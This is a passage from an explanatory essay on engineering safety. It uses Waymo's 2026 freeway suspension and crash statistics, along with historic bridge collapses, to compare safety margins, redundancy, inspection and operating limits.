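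Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), although the order applied only to California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

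A car does not brake for a closure it fails to recognise, so both the regulator and the company limited where the cars could drive.

Waymo's general safety record is strong. In its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo chose the method, but it uses crash reports it must file with a federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

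*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, found a similar figure, 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there were few data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute still had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo supplied voluntarily.

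Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo leaves them out because it has driven too few miles on them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the institute's study period. On surface streets, human drivers have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. If their rate on freeways were the same, Waymo would need about 14 million freeway miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

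Crash counts can also miss the danger. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone leaves the injury rate unchanged, even if workers had to jump out of the way. Regulators reacted to cars entering work zones, so they learned of the danger before it could show up in the crash figures.

### Margins against errors nobody foresaw

Engineers who favour large margins reply that extra strength also protects against mistakes. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis is evidence for their view. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that some of the steel plates joining its beams were only about half as thick as they should have been, yet the bridge stood for 40 years. It collapsed in August 2007, killing 13 people, when it was carrying construction materials as well as the weight added by earlier roadworks.

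The margin kept the bridge standing for decades, but it also hid the mistake. Photographs from 2003 show that some plates had already bowed, and no one acted on them. A margin that absorbs an error gives inspectors time to find it, but this helps only if they check the part that contains the error.

Ren and colleagues quote the engineer D. E. Allen's view that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". They accept that a large enough margin can cover some errors, but point out that it cannot control how often people make errors or how large those errors are.

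How much a margin helps depends on the size of the errors. Suppose errors reduce a structure's strength by anything from 0% to 60%, all equally likely. With a safety factor of 1.5, the structure fails if it loses more than a third of its strength, which happens in 44% of cases. With a factor of 2, it fails only if it loses more than half, which happens in 17% of cases. The larger factor requires a third more strength. A design check that caught five errors in eight would prevent as many failures without any added strength.

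This calculation treats an error as a loss of strength, much as an early model by Rackwitz treated errors as extra random variation. Ren and colleagues report Bosshard's objection that errors also affect the model of how the structure behaves. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, for instance, had the wrong model of how wind acts on a bridge deck. Doorn and Hansson's case for safety factors is therefore weaker for such errors.

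This also helps explain why the partial safety factors in design codes do not include human error. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* sets out why such errors are hard to treat in codes.

### Redundancy, inspection and operating limits

Redundancy means having a second part that can do the job when the first fails. The Silver Bridge had very little because it hung from chains with only two steel bars in each link, and when one bar broke, the whole bridge fell. A third or fourth bar in each link might have saved it, but thicker bars would have helped less against the crack that caused the break.

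A backup is much less useful if it fails for the same reasons as the part it backs up. Suppose a vehicle's obstacle detector misses one obstacle in 1,000. Two detectors that fail independently would both miss only one in a million. But if one-tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as low sun, the pair misses about one in 10,000, only ten times fewer than a single detector. Two neural networks trained on the same data are likely to miss some of the same obstacles, so adding a different kind of sensor may help more than adding a second copy.

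Inspection can find a problem even if no one predicted its cause. At Quebec, workers measured a bend in one compression member that grew from three-quarters of an inch to more than two inches in about a week. On the day of the collapse, Cooper telegraphed that no more load should go on the bridge, but the message did not reach the site in time. The measurements gave enough warning to save the workers, though probably not the bridge.

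Inspectors cannot find every fault. The crack in the Silver Bridge was about a tenth of an inch deep, inside a joint they could not examine without taking it apart. The United States still responded to the collapse by setting national standards for bridge inspection. Inspectors also look for corrosion, scour and other damage that design calculations may miss.

Checking a design before construction is usually cheaper than strengthening everything in it. Matousek and Schneider judged that careful review at the next stage would have caught about a third of the errors in their survey, and that extra checks could have caught about half. Ren and colleagues describe a model in which the chance that an error survives falls exponentially with checking time. If 10 hours of checking catch half of the errors, 20 hours catch three-quarters and 30 hours catch seven-eighths. Extra checking, like extra margin,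 has diminishing returns, so an engineer with a fixed budget will usually do best to spend some of it on each.

Operating limits keep a system away from conditions it may not withstand. They suit existing structures, which are expensive to strengthen. If a bridge cannot carry ordinary traffic safely, its owner can ban heavy trucks. In New Orleans, the Corps limited the water level in the damaged canals while it built permanent gates and pumps.

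Limits reduce what the system can do, and they may move the risk elsewhere. A taxi that cannot use the freeway has to take city streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions. But a limit can take effect immediately, while strengthening a bridge or retraining a driving system can take months.

A limit is only as reliable as the method used to enforce it. Waymo could have barred its cars from closed freeway lanes only, but the cars would have needed to recognise closures, which they had failed to do. A ban on all freeways rules out more driving, but a car can obey it by using a map.
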